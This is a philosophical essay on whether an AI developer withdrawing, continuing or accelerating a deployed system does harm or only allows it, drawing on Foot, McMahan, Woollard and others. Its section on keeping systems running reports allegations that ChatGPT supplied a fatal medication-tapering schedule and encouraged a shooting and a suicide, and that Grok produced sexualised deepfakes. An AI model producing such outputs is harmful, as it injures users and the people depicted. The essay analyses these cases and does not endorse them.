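# Conflicting constraints when every option open to an AI developer involves doing harm

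## What is the choice, and why does a rule against doing harm not settle it?

Deontology is a family of moral theories on which some choices are wrong even when they would lead to the best results. Its main rival, consequentialism, judges a choice by the state of the world it brings about, so a large enough benefit can justify almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the disagreement with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If killing the healthy patient would have no other relevant effects, a consequentialist has to approve of it. A deontologist holds that the surgeon may not do it because it would violate a constraint, which is a moral requirement not to treat people in a certain way even when doing so would bring better results.

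Most people can obey a constraint against doing harm by not acting. An AI developer whose system is already in wide use may not have that option. It can withdraw the system (Halt), keep it running as it is (Continue) or press on to a stronger one (Race), and each of these can look like doing harm. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto, reported by Fortune (2023), that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that the deaths the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder", a charge broad enough to cover Halt. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made a case against Race by arguing that development is advancing at an unsafe pace, according to Foster (2026), in *AI leaders call for a slowdown*. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also gave a reason to oppose Race when she called the stakes of over-regulating AI minuscule beside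 those of under-regulating it. Continue can look like doing harm because, if a system's errors are killing people, the developer is choosing to keep it running.

### Foot's Rescue case

Deontologists distinguish doing harm, which means bringing it about, from allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it, and they hold that doing harm is harder to justify. In *Killing and Letting Die*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot tests the distinction with a well-known pair of cases. In both, a driver is hurrying by jeep to save five people who are about to drown in the tide. In Rescue I, the driver hears of one person elsewhere who needs saving from some other disaster. There is no time to save everyone, so the driver goes on to the five and leaves the one to die. In Rescue II, one person is trapped on the narrow, rocky road to the shore and is in no danger unless the jeep comes through. The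 driver would have to drive over that person to reach the five.

Foot concludes that the driver may not drive on, so the driver stops and the five drown. In both stories the choice is between one death and five, and the driver would much rather that nobody died. The stories differ in how the one person would die. Foot identifies the sequence of events that leads to a death and asks who started it. In Rescue I the lone person dies in some other disaster, while in Rescue II the driver would start the fatal sequence by running the person over with the jeep.

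According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot counts both starting a harmful sequence and sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped as doing harm. Failing to step in counts as allowing harm, as does enabling it by removing a barrier to a harm already on its way. A person can do harm without moving, though. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) remarks that an actor who never turns up spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. The constraint against doing harm also covers harms that nobody wants. On Foot's view, we may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while manufacturing a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning is a side effect. A developer is therefore not exempt merely because it regrets every death.

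Foot appeals to two kinds of rights to explain why the origin of a harm matters so much. People have rights to non-interference, and they sometimes have rights to goods or services, such as a rescue. Rights to non-interference are usually more stringent, meaning that it takes more to justify acting against them. The trapped person's right not to be run over therefore stands even though the five badly need the road. Warren Quinn, another defender of the distinction, supported this ranking by arguing that if others could destroy someone's body whenever they stood to gain more than that person stood to lose, the person would have no real say over it, and it would not be theirs in any interesting sense. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument does not show what is special about non-interference, since one could equally well divide rights into those over the upper and the lower half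 of the body and give one half priority.

James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In one of his stories, Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the other, Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones. Quinn replied that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that two acts with no justification may be equally bad. The police may enter a home on grounds that would not excuse an ordinary citizen, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. Rachels's cases are in any case a poor guide to a developer's decision, because each of the developer's options has serious reasons behind it and the question is whether those reasons justify the harm.

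The Rescue verdict also assumes that the good of saving five people does not make up for the harm of driving over one. Showing that doing harm is worse than allowing it does not establish this. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan in adding a second principle, that reasons against doing harm outweigh reasons to confer benefits of the same size. An AI system that helps millions and injures some of them raises the same question, and a deontologist who accepts the second principle will not simply subtract the injuries from the help.

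### A case with invented figures

Suppose a developer has deployed an AI that gives medical advice. All the figures below are invented, including the chance of catastrophe in the last row.

| Option | What the developer does | What follows (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Withdraws the system | 40 of the 10 million people who rely on it die |
| Continue | Keeps the system running as it is | Its errors kill 100 of the 100 million people exposed to it |
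| Race | Brings in a stronger replacement | Both groups are safe, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the replacement kills all 8 billion people |

The developer knows these figures and, for now, has no other option. Halt and Continue each lead to a known number of deaths. Race most probably kills no one, but it certainly exposes everyone alive to a chance of death. Philosophers call this risk imposition, whether or not the harm follows.

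Foot's distinction settled Rescue II because driving on would do harm, while stopping would only allow it. Driving on therefore needed a far stronger justification than stopping, and saving five lives was not enough. Now suppose that Halt, Continue and Race all do harm. A principle that makes doing harm harder to justify than allowing it can't help a developer choose among them, because none of them merely allows harm. Foot saw that such cases exist. The driver of a runaway tram, who will kill someone on whichever track the tram takes, faces in Foot's words "a conflict of negative duties".

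Cases like that are unusual, because duties not to do things rarely conflict. A person can refrain from killing, stealing and poisoning all at once, usually by staying put. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that even a drive to the supermarket slightly alters traffic, which changes when people conceive children and so which people come to exist. Some of those people will later cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. If constraints on doing harm apply to such remote effects, MacAskill and Mogensen argue, the standard deontological view tells us to do as little as possible. They consider this absurd and think deontologists must find a way to avoid it. The shopper could at least comply by staying home, but if the developer in the invented case leaves everything as it is, that means Continue, and 100 people die of the system's errors.

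A rule against doing harm fails to settle the choice only because all three options count as doing harm. If withdrawing the system merely ended a service, the 40 deaths under Halt would be deaths allowed, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm would again help the developer choose. The same would be true if Continue were only a failure to prevent harm. On Foot's account, whether an option does or allows harm depends on who started or sustained the fatal sequence. The table's wording cannot settle that, even though "its errors kill" sounds like doing harm and "people who rely on it die" sounds like allowing it.

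### Infringing a right and violating it

Even if every option went against somebody's rights, the developer would not necessarily have to act wrongly. Thomson (1976), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, distinguishes infringing a right, which is acting against it, from violating a right, which is infringing it wrongly. In Thomson's example, a child will die without protein, and a neighbour who is away for the weekend and can't be reached keeps steaks in a locked freezer on the back porch. Most people would say that one may break in and take a steak. But Thomson argues that the neighbour did have a right that nobody do this, because otherwise it would be hard to see why one must afterwards pay for the steak and the damage. The break-in therefore infringes the right without violating it.

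Some philosophers, known as specificationists, hold that such cases involve no infringement of rights. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, illustrates their view with a case adapted from Joel Feinberg, in which a hiker caught in a blizzard survives by breaking into an empty cabin. On one specificationist account, the owner's right always contained an exception for people who would die without shelter, so the hiker infringes no right. If rights include all their exceptions, then whichever option is permissible for the developer, the people it kills had no right against it, and the rights only seemed to conflict because nobody had stated them in full.

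Thomson has an objection to this that seems to me... 

hard to answer. We cannot write the exceptions into a right until we know when the act is permissible, so the finished right cannot explain why the act is permissible. And if the owner had no claim, the debt for the window remains unexplained. Spafford disputes the step from debt to infringement. Suppose that a glitch sends someone an email, apparently from you, giving permission for an act that will cost you dearly, and the recipient innocently goes ahead. The recipient has acted against your right, yet it seems unfair to make that person alone bear the cost. Spafford concludes that infringing a right does not automatically create a duty to compensate. The example gets much of its force from the recipient's ignorance, though, and a developer who chooses with the death figures in hand cannot plead that. Thomson's vocabulary also survives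 if Spafford is right, since a right can give way to a weightier one whether or not money changes hands afterwards.

### Hard choices, conflicts and dilemmas

Some decisions that people call dilemmas are only hard choices, in which one option may be right but the agent does not know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn during the Second World War between joining the fight against Germany and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. On one reading, the student's trouble is that he does not know the consequences. He should go if he knew he would make a difference to the war, and stay if he knew he would not.

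Constraints conflict when every option goes against at least one of them, whether or not the agent knows it. Such a conflict can be easy to resolve. Plato's Socrates discusses a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. Returning the weapon would endanger people, and keeping it would break the man's obligation to return it. Hardly anyone would hesitate to say he should keep it, since the duty to protect people overrides that obligation.

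In a genuine moral dilemma, no requirement overrides the others, and the agent does wrong whatever they choose. The standard example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard orders Sophie to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will die. Philosophers call this a prohibition dilemma because every available option is forbidden. They disagree about whether such dilemmas are possible, and Kant thought a conflict of duties inconceivable.

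In the invented case, the developer knows how many people will die under Halt and Continue, and knows the odds under Race, so it does not face the kind of ignorance that may have troubled Sartre's student. If the choice is still hard, it is because the claims of the people affected are hard to weigh. In Thomson's terms, the developer faces a conflict of constraints if Halt, Continue and Race each infringe someone's right, and a prohibition dilemma only if each would violate one. An apology or a payment to the bereaved would not show which of these the developer had faced, since the person who broke into the freezer owed the price of a steak despite having done nothing wrong.

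## Does withdrawing a system do harm, or only end help?

A developer can halt in three ways: it can switch off a service, withhold a finished model, or stop work on the next one. Only the first takes something away from people. In the invented case, Halt means switching off the medical adviser, and 40 people then die of illnesses the developer did not cause. This makes Halt look like ending help rather than doing harm. But someone at the company has to order the shutdown, and the 40 would live if nobody did.

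### Four cases of removing a barrier

Philosophers have argued for decades about acts of this kind, usually with nets and respirators in place of software. The act removes something that was holding off a death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares four examples:

- **Impoverished Village.** You have given your accountant full power over your money. Through a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save people in a remote village. You phone to stop it.
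- **Hospital.** A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator. Five more patients arrive who will die without it, so the doctor unplugs the first patient, who dies.
- **Burning Building.** Someone leaps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy then pulls the net away.
- **Gallows.** An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever.

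In all four cases, somebody acts, and people die who would otherwise have lived. Yet the phone call and the unplugging seem only to end help, while the enemy and the person at the lever seem to kill. The encyclopedia sorts philosophers' responses into four groups.

| View | Defenders | What removing a barrier counts as |
|---|---|---|
| All doings | Quinn, Bennett | Doing harm, because the victim dies through something the agent did |
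| All allowings | Foot, Rickless | Allowing harm, because the danger came from elsewhere |
| Depends on the case | McMahan, Woollard | Doing harm in some cases and allowing it in others |
| A third category | Hanser, Hall, Barry and Øverland | Neither doing harm nor merely allowing it |

Quinn's view fits the net and gallows cases but has trouble with the hospital case. Quinn thought some withdrawals of aid might need special treatment but, as the survey article *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out, never explained what that treatment would be.

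Samuel Rickless has the opposite problem. *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011) defends the view that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it, so Rickless has to explain why the enemy with the net seems to be a killer. Rickless argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. Rickless thinks a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would merely allow the first jumper to die. On this view, Gallows is not a counterexample because nothing threatened the man until someone pulled the lever.

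Giving both removers the same good motive tests the point about malice. In a version from *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a private citizen takes a net from under a falling stranger to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. If the net is his own, he seems only to be refusing the stranger the use of it, but if it belongs to the stranger, he seems to do the stranger harm and to act impermissibly. His motive is the same in both cases, so malice cannot explain the different verdicts, but ownership seems to matter.

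Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland classify such acts as enabling harm, which they distinguish from both doing and allowing it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains that they count an agent as doing harm when a complete causal process connects the agent's action to the injury. Pushing a cart downhill into someone is a clear example. If the cart is already rolling and the agent removes a rock that would have stopped it, the agent has acted, but no such process runs from the agent to the victim. Barry and Øverland cite surveys in which people disagree about how to classify the rock case. People are also much more likely to say that the agent did harm if the agent knew the injury would be severe and could easily have left the rock alone. Their judgments about the push don't vary in this way. Barry and Øverland conclude that we must sacrifice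 more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

The other defenders of a third category think ownership matters. Matthew Hanser calls these acts "preventing people from being saved" and treats them as no worse than allowing harm, unless the thing the victim needs belongs to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall also gives great weight to who has a right to the resource. So philosophers often agree that it matters whose help was withdrawn, even when they disagree about what to call the withdrawal.

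### McMahan's tests applied to a medical adviser

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, Jeff McMahan asks what leads us to describe some withdrawals of aid as killing and others as letting die. On his account, someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if they provided the barrier and it either needs more from them to keep working or is not yet working. Otherwise they do harm.

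Suppose that the medical adviser runs on the developer's servers. The developer built and supplies the adviser, so the developer passes the test of having provided the barrier. The service is not self-sustaining, since it needs electricity, computing hardware and staff for as long as it runs. In McMahan's view, aid that keeps drawing on the provider's resources counts as continuing aid even if the provider doesn't have to do anything to keep it going. If the developer withdraws the service, it therefore merely allows harm, both to users in the middle of a treatment, for whom the aid is already in operation, and to users who will not fall ill until next year, for whom it is not.

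The result would be different if a hospital had bought a copy of the model and ran it on its own computers. The copy would work without any further help from the developer, so by McMahan's tests, the developer would be doing harm if it sent out an update that disabled it. A government that ordered the hosted service off would have supplied none of the advice. Unless it was acting on the developer's behalf, it would resemble the person who takes away a net that somebody else put up. It might have excellent reasons, but they would have to be good enough to justify doing harm.

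For the hosted service, then, the tests remove the conflict of constraints. Under Halt, 40 people whom the developer could have gone on helping would die, but the developer would not kill them. It may halt for the same reason that the driver in Rescue II may stop the jeep. The lower number of deaths is also a reason to choose Halt over Continue, under which the system's errors kill 100 people.

### Do the tests assume what they are meant to show?

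*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) argues that McMahan's tests have a moral judgement built into them. McMahan explains when aid is self-sustaining by referring to resources that "properly belong to the Provider", and people may presumably rightfully use what properly belongs to them as they like. If we call a withdrawal "letting die" because the provider was entitled to withdraw, we cannot then say that it was permissible because it was letting die.

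The paper proposes a test that does not mention entitlement. Roughly, you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision, say because you were unconscious. By this test, a mother who does not feed her baby lets it die, however wicked she is, because the baby would also have died if she had been unconscious, but a doctor who removes a feeding tube causes a death. But in 1993 the Law Lords authorised the removal of a feeding tube from Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state, and regarded this as letting him die. According to the paper, the doctors would have let Bland die if they had instead not replaced a bag of nutrition when it ran out.

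If everyone at the AI company fell asleep tonight, the medical adviser would probably still be running in the morning. So on this test, switching it off causes the 40 deaths. If the company instead let its server contract expire, it would let the same 40 people die. The developer's duties seem unlikely to change so much between shutting the system down on the 30th and letting the contract expire on the 31st.

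The paper would not require us to believe it, because it denies that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die. It calls it absurd to suppose that one may never withdraw aid that one was free not to give. Bennett classes removing a barrier as a doing, but similarly holds that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it. Neither position implies that Halt creates a conflict of constraints. That conflict arises only if switching off one's own service is doing harm and doing harm is especially hard to justify. Quinn comes closest to holding both claims, but left room for exceptions in cases of withdrawn aid.

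There is also a reason to treat Halt leniently even if it is a killing. Frances Kamm observes that when we let someone die, they lose only the life they would have had with our help. Some killings share this feature, and Kamm thinks a killing that shares the morally important features of letting die is no worse than letting die. The patients who die under Halt lose only the life the adviser would have given them, provided they would have died without it anyway. If the company's delivery van runs over a pedestrian, however, the pedestrian loses a life that did not depend on the company's help.

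Even so, not every shutdown is acceptable. Suppose a man pulls his own net from under a falling stranger because the heat might damage its expensive frame. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* grants that many people would call this murder, although few would say so if he had declined to bring the net. The article responds that it matters both whether we act and whether we do harm, so allowing harm by acting can be worse than allowing it by not acting. A developer that switched off the medical adviser to save on electricity would be in roughly the same position as this man, but it would have a much better defence if it did so because the adviser's errors were killing people.

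### Promises and reliance

A developer may have given up some of its freedom to withdraw. Woollard describes a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope with a parked car between him and the boulder. Bob has been bitten by a snake and will die unless he drives to hospital at once. Woollard thinks Bob may take the car if it is his own, but not if it is Victor's, because removing Victor's own protection would do him harm. The difference is that Victor then has a claim to the car that does not depend on his needing it.

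Users can acquire claims of this kind. A hospital that has paid for a year of access has a stronger claim to the service than someone who came across it yesterday, though it does not own the developer's servers. Accounts differ on whether such a claim turns a withdrawal into doing harm. McMahan says that a mother who starves her baby lets it die, even though she has a duty to feed it. By the same reasoning, a developer that breaks its contract wrongs its users but still lets them die. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* contrasts this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that an agent lets a patient die only if the agent was at liberty to behave as they did. On Thomson's view, the developer did not merely let its users die, because its contract meant it was not at liberty to withdraw the system.

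Either way, the contract gives the hospital a right that Halt infringes, so the constraints conflict again. But this right may be much easier to override than the right not to be killed. If the system is killing 100 people, a contract to keep it running is a weak reason to let it continue, much like the obligation to return the weapon in Plato's example.

Reliance raises a harder problem, because people can rely on a service that nobody promised them. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people act on reasonable beliefs that a barrier will stay in place. In a case of Quinn's, a man usually stokes an aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. He allows the death but does not kill the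 neighbour. But if he had also told the neighbour, years before, to get rid of the electric heater, the neighbour would be cold partly because of him.

An AI developer could do something similar on a larger scale. If patients stop seeing doctors because the medical adviser is free, and a clinic closes for lack of patients, some people will have less help after Halt than if the adviser had never existed. The number of deaths under Halt does not show how many people are in this position. Suppose that 30 of the 40 would have died without the adviser anyway, and the other 10 would have gone to the clinic. Halt only ends a benefit for the 30, but it leaves the 10 worse off than if the developer had never offered the adviser.

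In one formulation of McMahan's test, an agent who withdraws aid lets someone die if the agent is not causally responsible for their need. The developer may well be responsible for the need of the 10. McMahan considers someone who infects a person with a deadly disease, keeps them alive for a time and then stops. McMahan thinks that stopping is still letting die, but that it may make it true that the infection killed the person. On this reasoning, the harm to the 10 would lie in the developer's earlier decision to draw patients away from the clinic. That charge is plausible if the developer told people that they no longer needed doctors, but much weaker if it merely offered something better, since we do not usually say that a good new bakery harms the customers of the one it replaces. Giving notice or withdrawing the system in phases would also weaken the charge, because people would have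 time to find other help.

Withdrawing a system can also create a new harm. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* describes a hypothetical drug to which the body adapts so completely that a patient who stops taking it dies of shock rather than the original disease. Withdrawing the drug is killing, because it introduces a new cause of death. A companion chatbot might be like this for a few of its users. A user who was lonely before and is lonely again has lost a benefit, but one who was managing well enough, came to depend on the chatbot and falls apart when it is withdrawn has suffered an injury that would not have occurred if the chatbot had never existed. A developer that expects to have users like that can't describe its decision as merely ending help.

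### Does slowing AI kill people?

These complications hardly arise if the developer withholds a finished model, because nobody depends on it yet and there is no barrier to remove. Even if the developer announces a release date and then cancels, it is like the person who phones the accountant, because the aid came from the developer and had not begun to work. People who made plans around the announcement may have a complaint. If the developer never builds the next model, there is even less to complain about, since it has only failed to prevent whatever deaths the model would have prevented.

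Marc Andreessen nevertheless called such deaths a form of murder in his manifesto. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues more carefully that delay is harmful. He points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might prevent most of these deaths. He therefore rejects the comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, and likens humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

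Bostrom's simplest model compares never launching superintelligence with launching it at once. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how good the medicine turns out to be. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the same calculation would put it at 33 per cent.

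The daily death toll would equal the deaths caused by a day's delay only if the new treatments saved everybody and each day lost in the laboratory delayed treatment by a day. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human level would bring death rates down quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it, since safety research should go faster once there is a real system to study. Withholding a finished model can therefore save lives on this analysis, although Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for acceleration, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

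Life-expectancy calculations ignore who does harm, because they give a lost year of life the same weight whether an AI or a disease takes it. Such a calculation can show that a patient with heart disease would benefit from an operation, but if a surgeon declines to operate, it is the disease, not the surgeon, that kills the patient. Similarly, a developer that declines to build superintelligence did not cause the illnesses from which people are dying and is not sustaining them.

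On one view, people who miss a cure are harmed because they are worse off than they would have been. But whether we think of something as a loss depends a good deal on how it is described. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one response would save 200 for certain and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same option was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Saying "Slowing AI will cost lives" rather than "AI could save lives" may affect our judgment in a similar way.

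The distinction between doing and allowing harm is more than a matter of wording. Kamm imagines driving five healthy people to get an antivenom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town. One healthy person is blocking the road, and there is no time to go round. Everyone involved stands to lose a life they now have, so nobody's death counts as merely a missed gain, yet it still seems wrong to run the one person over. Kamm adds that, in most cases, the right comparison is with what would happen if the agent did not intervene. If a developer does not intervene to stop cancer, people go on dying of it and miss a benefit, though it may be the largest one anybody could give them.

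If missing out on a cure were enough to make someone a murder victim, a gifted biologist who left the laboratory to teach in a primary school would be a murderer, and so would anyone who spent money on a holiday that could have gone to medical research. Allowing people to die can still be seriously wrong, especially when helping them would require little sacrifice. In a passage quoted in Stafforini's *doing and allowing*, McMahan finds it hard to believe that how a person acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of a life that is lost. Anyone who shares that doubt will want the developer to give great weight to the people whom a delay would leave to die. That gives the developer a strong reason to help them, but it does not create a constraint against halting.

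Andreessen's charge has more force against people who stop somebody else from developing a cure. A developer that successfully campaigns for a ban on all advanced AI prevents others from providing their systems, as well as withholding its own. Barry and Øverland would count this as enabling harm, and Hanser thinks it is worse than allowing harm when the means of saving the victims belongs to somebody else. Even so, it would be murder only if nothing justified it, and supporters of a ban believe that the rescue they are stopping would itself endanger people's lives, as the drive to the shore did in Rescue II.

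## Does keeping a harmful system running do harm?

The 100 people who die under Continue die because of the adviser's own answers. This makes it hard to describe the developer as a bystander, even though it changes nothing and might therefore seem to have an even better defence than under Halt.

### Two lawsuits and an investigation

Real cases are less clear than the invented one. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In a federal court in Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that it could not have known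 what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

These suits are among many. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October. The eight state complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, so they are closer to one accusation than eight. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, filed three suits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. All of these are allegations. In late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the families in San Francisco still did not know whether the law could hold a developer responsible for such deaths.

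The third case concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is available on his social network X. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom began investigating X after reports that people were using Grok to undress others in pictures and to make sexualised images of children. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) put the possible fine at £18 million or 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. xAI promised to do better, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found such pictures. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its inquiry in October. What Grok produced is less open to dispute, because investigators can look at the pictures, whereas nobody can observe what a person who has died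 would have done without ChatGPT.

Courts can find a company negligent for failing to prevent harm, so a verdict against any of these companies would not show that the company had done harm in the philosophers' sense.

### Foot's four relations to a harmful sequence

The medical adviser could supply an example of each of the four relations to a harmful sequence that Foot distinguishes.

| Relation | Example | Foot's classification |
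|---|---|---|
| Initiating: setting the sequence going | The adviser recommends a fatal dose to a healthy patient | Doing harm |
| Sustaining: keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped | A patient on a dangerous dose has doubts, and the adviser talks them out of stopping | Doing harm |
| Enabling: removing a barrier that would have stopped it | The adviser used to catch doctors' prescribing errors, and the developer turns that feature off | Allowing harm |
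| Forbearing to prevent: not stepping in to stop it | The developer never adds such a feature | Allowing harm |

Continue can look like the last of these, since the developer launched the adviser some time ago and now merely fails to stop it, but under Continue the developer keeps starting new harmful sequences. A patient who will receive a fatal answer next Thursday, for example, is in no danger from the adviser today. The sequence that kills this patient begins on Thursday, when the adviser produces the answer on computers the developer is still paying to power.

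The test from *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, based on what would have happened if the agent had made no decision, supports the opposite conclusion. The adviser would go on giving fatal answers if no one at the company made a decision, so on this test Continue would merely let 100 people die.

Jonathan Bennett has a case that counts against any test of this kind. A man finds himself sitting on someone's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but he stays perfectly still and she suffocates. He seems to kill her, even though he would also have stayed there if he had been unconscious. The developer's position is similar because its system is already harming people. Even if the developer makes no new decision under Continue, it may be doing more than allowing the deaths.

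### Quinn's train

Quinn thought that a person could kill by leaving a machine alone. In his example, you are on a train that is taking you to rescue five people, and you see someone trapped on the track ahead. You could pull the cord to stop the train, but freeing the person would take too long for you to save the five. You leave the cord alone and the train kills the trapped person. Quinn counted this as doing harm, because you control the train and you want it to go on. If you had failed to stop it for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have allowed the death.

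On this view, a developer kills the 100 if it keeps the adviser running for revenue, or even for the patients the adviser helps. If it just hasn't got round to switching the adviser off, and would be happy for somebody else to do it, it lets them die.

That view is lenient towards neglect, and Woollard gives reasons to doubt it in *The New Trolley Problem*. Suppose a log is rolling towards your enemy, and you could stop it with a stone but don't, because you want your enemy hurt. You have control and intend the harm, but you are only allowing it. If instead your car skids towards a pedestrian and you are too frightened to swerve, you do harm without intending it. Woollard suggests that the difference depends on how closely we identify a person with an object. We treat a car as an extension of its driver's body, so the driver counts as doing what the car does. A company that trains and runs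 the adviser, and puts its name on it, seems at least as close to it as a driver is to a car, whatever the company's motives for leaving it on.

### Woollard's chain of substantial facts

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) develops Foot's idea of a harmful sequence into a more exact test. In the earlier example, Bob has a snake bite and Victor is trapped on the slope. Bob does harm if he pushes a boulder that is blocking the road down the slope onto Victor, but he merely allows harm if the boulder is already rolling and he does not park his car in its path.

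Woollard explains the difference by sorting the facts relevant to Victor's death. Facts that something is the case, such as that the boulder rolled down the hill, are "substantial", meaning that they can be links in a causal chain. Facts that something is not the case, such as that there was no wall in the way, are usually only background conditions. An agent does harm if a fact about their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it, and merely allows harm if every relevant fact about their behaviour is a background condition.

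An action can also be a mere background condition. When Bob drives his own car out of the boulder's path, his driving matters to Victor's death only because the car is no longer there. If the boulder had been too big for a car to stop, Bob's driving off would have made no difference to Victor.

Halt passes this test easily. Switching off the adviser matters to the 40 only because its help is then absent, and it would be irrelevant if that help could not have saved them. Under Continue, a chain of positive facts connects the developer to a death. The developer's computers generate an answer that recommends a dose, the patient takes it, and the dose kills the patient. Because the adviser is a hosted service running on the developer's resources, the developer can withdraw it without doing harm, but is also at the start of the chain when an answer kills somebody.

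Woollard also replies to Howard-Snyder's objection about the upper and lower halves of the body. Quinn pointed out that your body is hardly yours if others may damage it for their own greater gain. Woollard adds that it is not really yours either if you must let others use it whenever they need it more. To own even your body, you need protection from both kinds of imposition. A constraint against doing harm protects you from the first, and a permission to allow harm from the second. Giving priority to one half of the body would not protect you from either.

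### Does the user's choice break the chain?

In each documented case, a person stands between the model's output and the harm. Woollard remarks that we do not usually say that someone has done harm, or even allowed it, if the sequence "ran wholly through another's independent will". This remark does not cover cases where the sequence ran only partly through another person's will, or where that will was not independent.

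If the parents in the epilepsy case are right, their daughter chose to reduce her medication, but she did so because ChatGPT had given her a schedule. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong instructions can't excuse the mistake by saying the customer took the pills voluntarily. It would be different if the customer had been told plainly that the instructions were unreliable and had decided to take the chance.

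Suicide is harder to judge because it depends on the victim's own decision. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to kill herself (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). That allegation implies that the daughter did not make the decision independently.

The Florida shooter decided to kill strangers, and that decision makes OpenAI's connection to their deaths much less direct. In its defence, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. Such a duty is a duty to prevent harm, so OpenAI is presenting itself as having at most failed to prevent the shooting. The plaintiff, however, uses the word "encouraged". If a human friend had urged the shooter on, we would probably not say that the friend killed the victims, but we would hardly call the friend a bystander.

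X took a similar line about Grok. Its safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would suffer the consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune. The user picks the victim and asks for the picture, but Grok makes it, so the harm doesn't come about wholly through the user's will. A print shop that forges documents to order is in much the same position, and few people would think the customer's guilt clears the shop.

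### Does the model's own action break the chain?

In a paper on driverless cars, Woollard considers whether a machine could itself do the harm. Being struck by lightning does not infringe anybody's rights, so it matters whether an autonomous machine is more like a human driver or more like the weather. The philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think such machines are more like the weather, because they lack the consciousness needed for beliefs and desires. Christian List thinks a driverless car could in principle make moral judgements and be morally responsible. Sven Nyholm thinks that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should regard it as a supervised subordinate.

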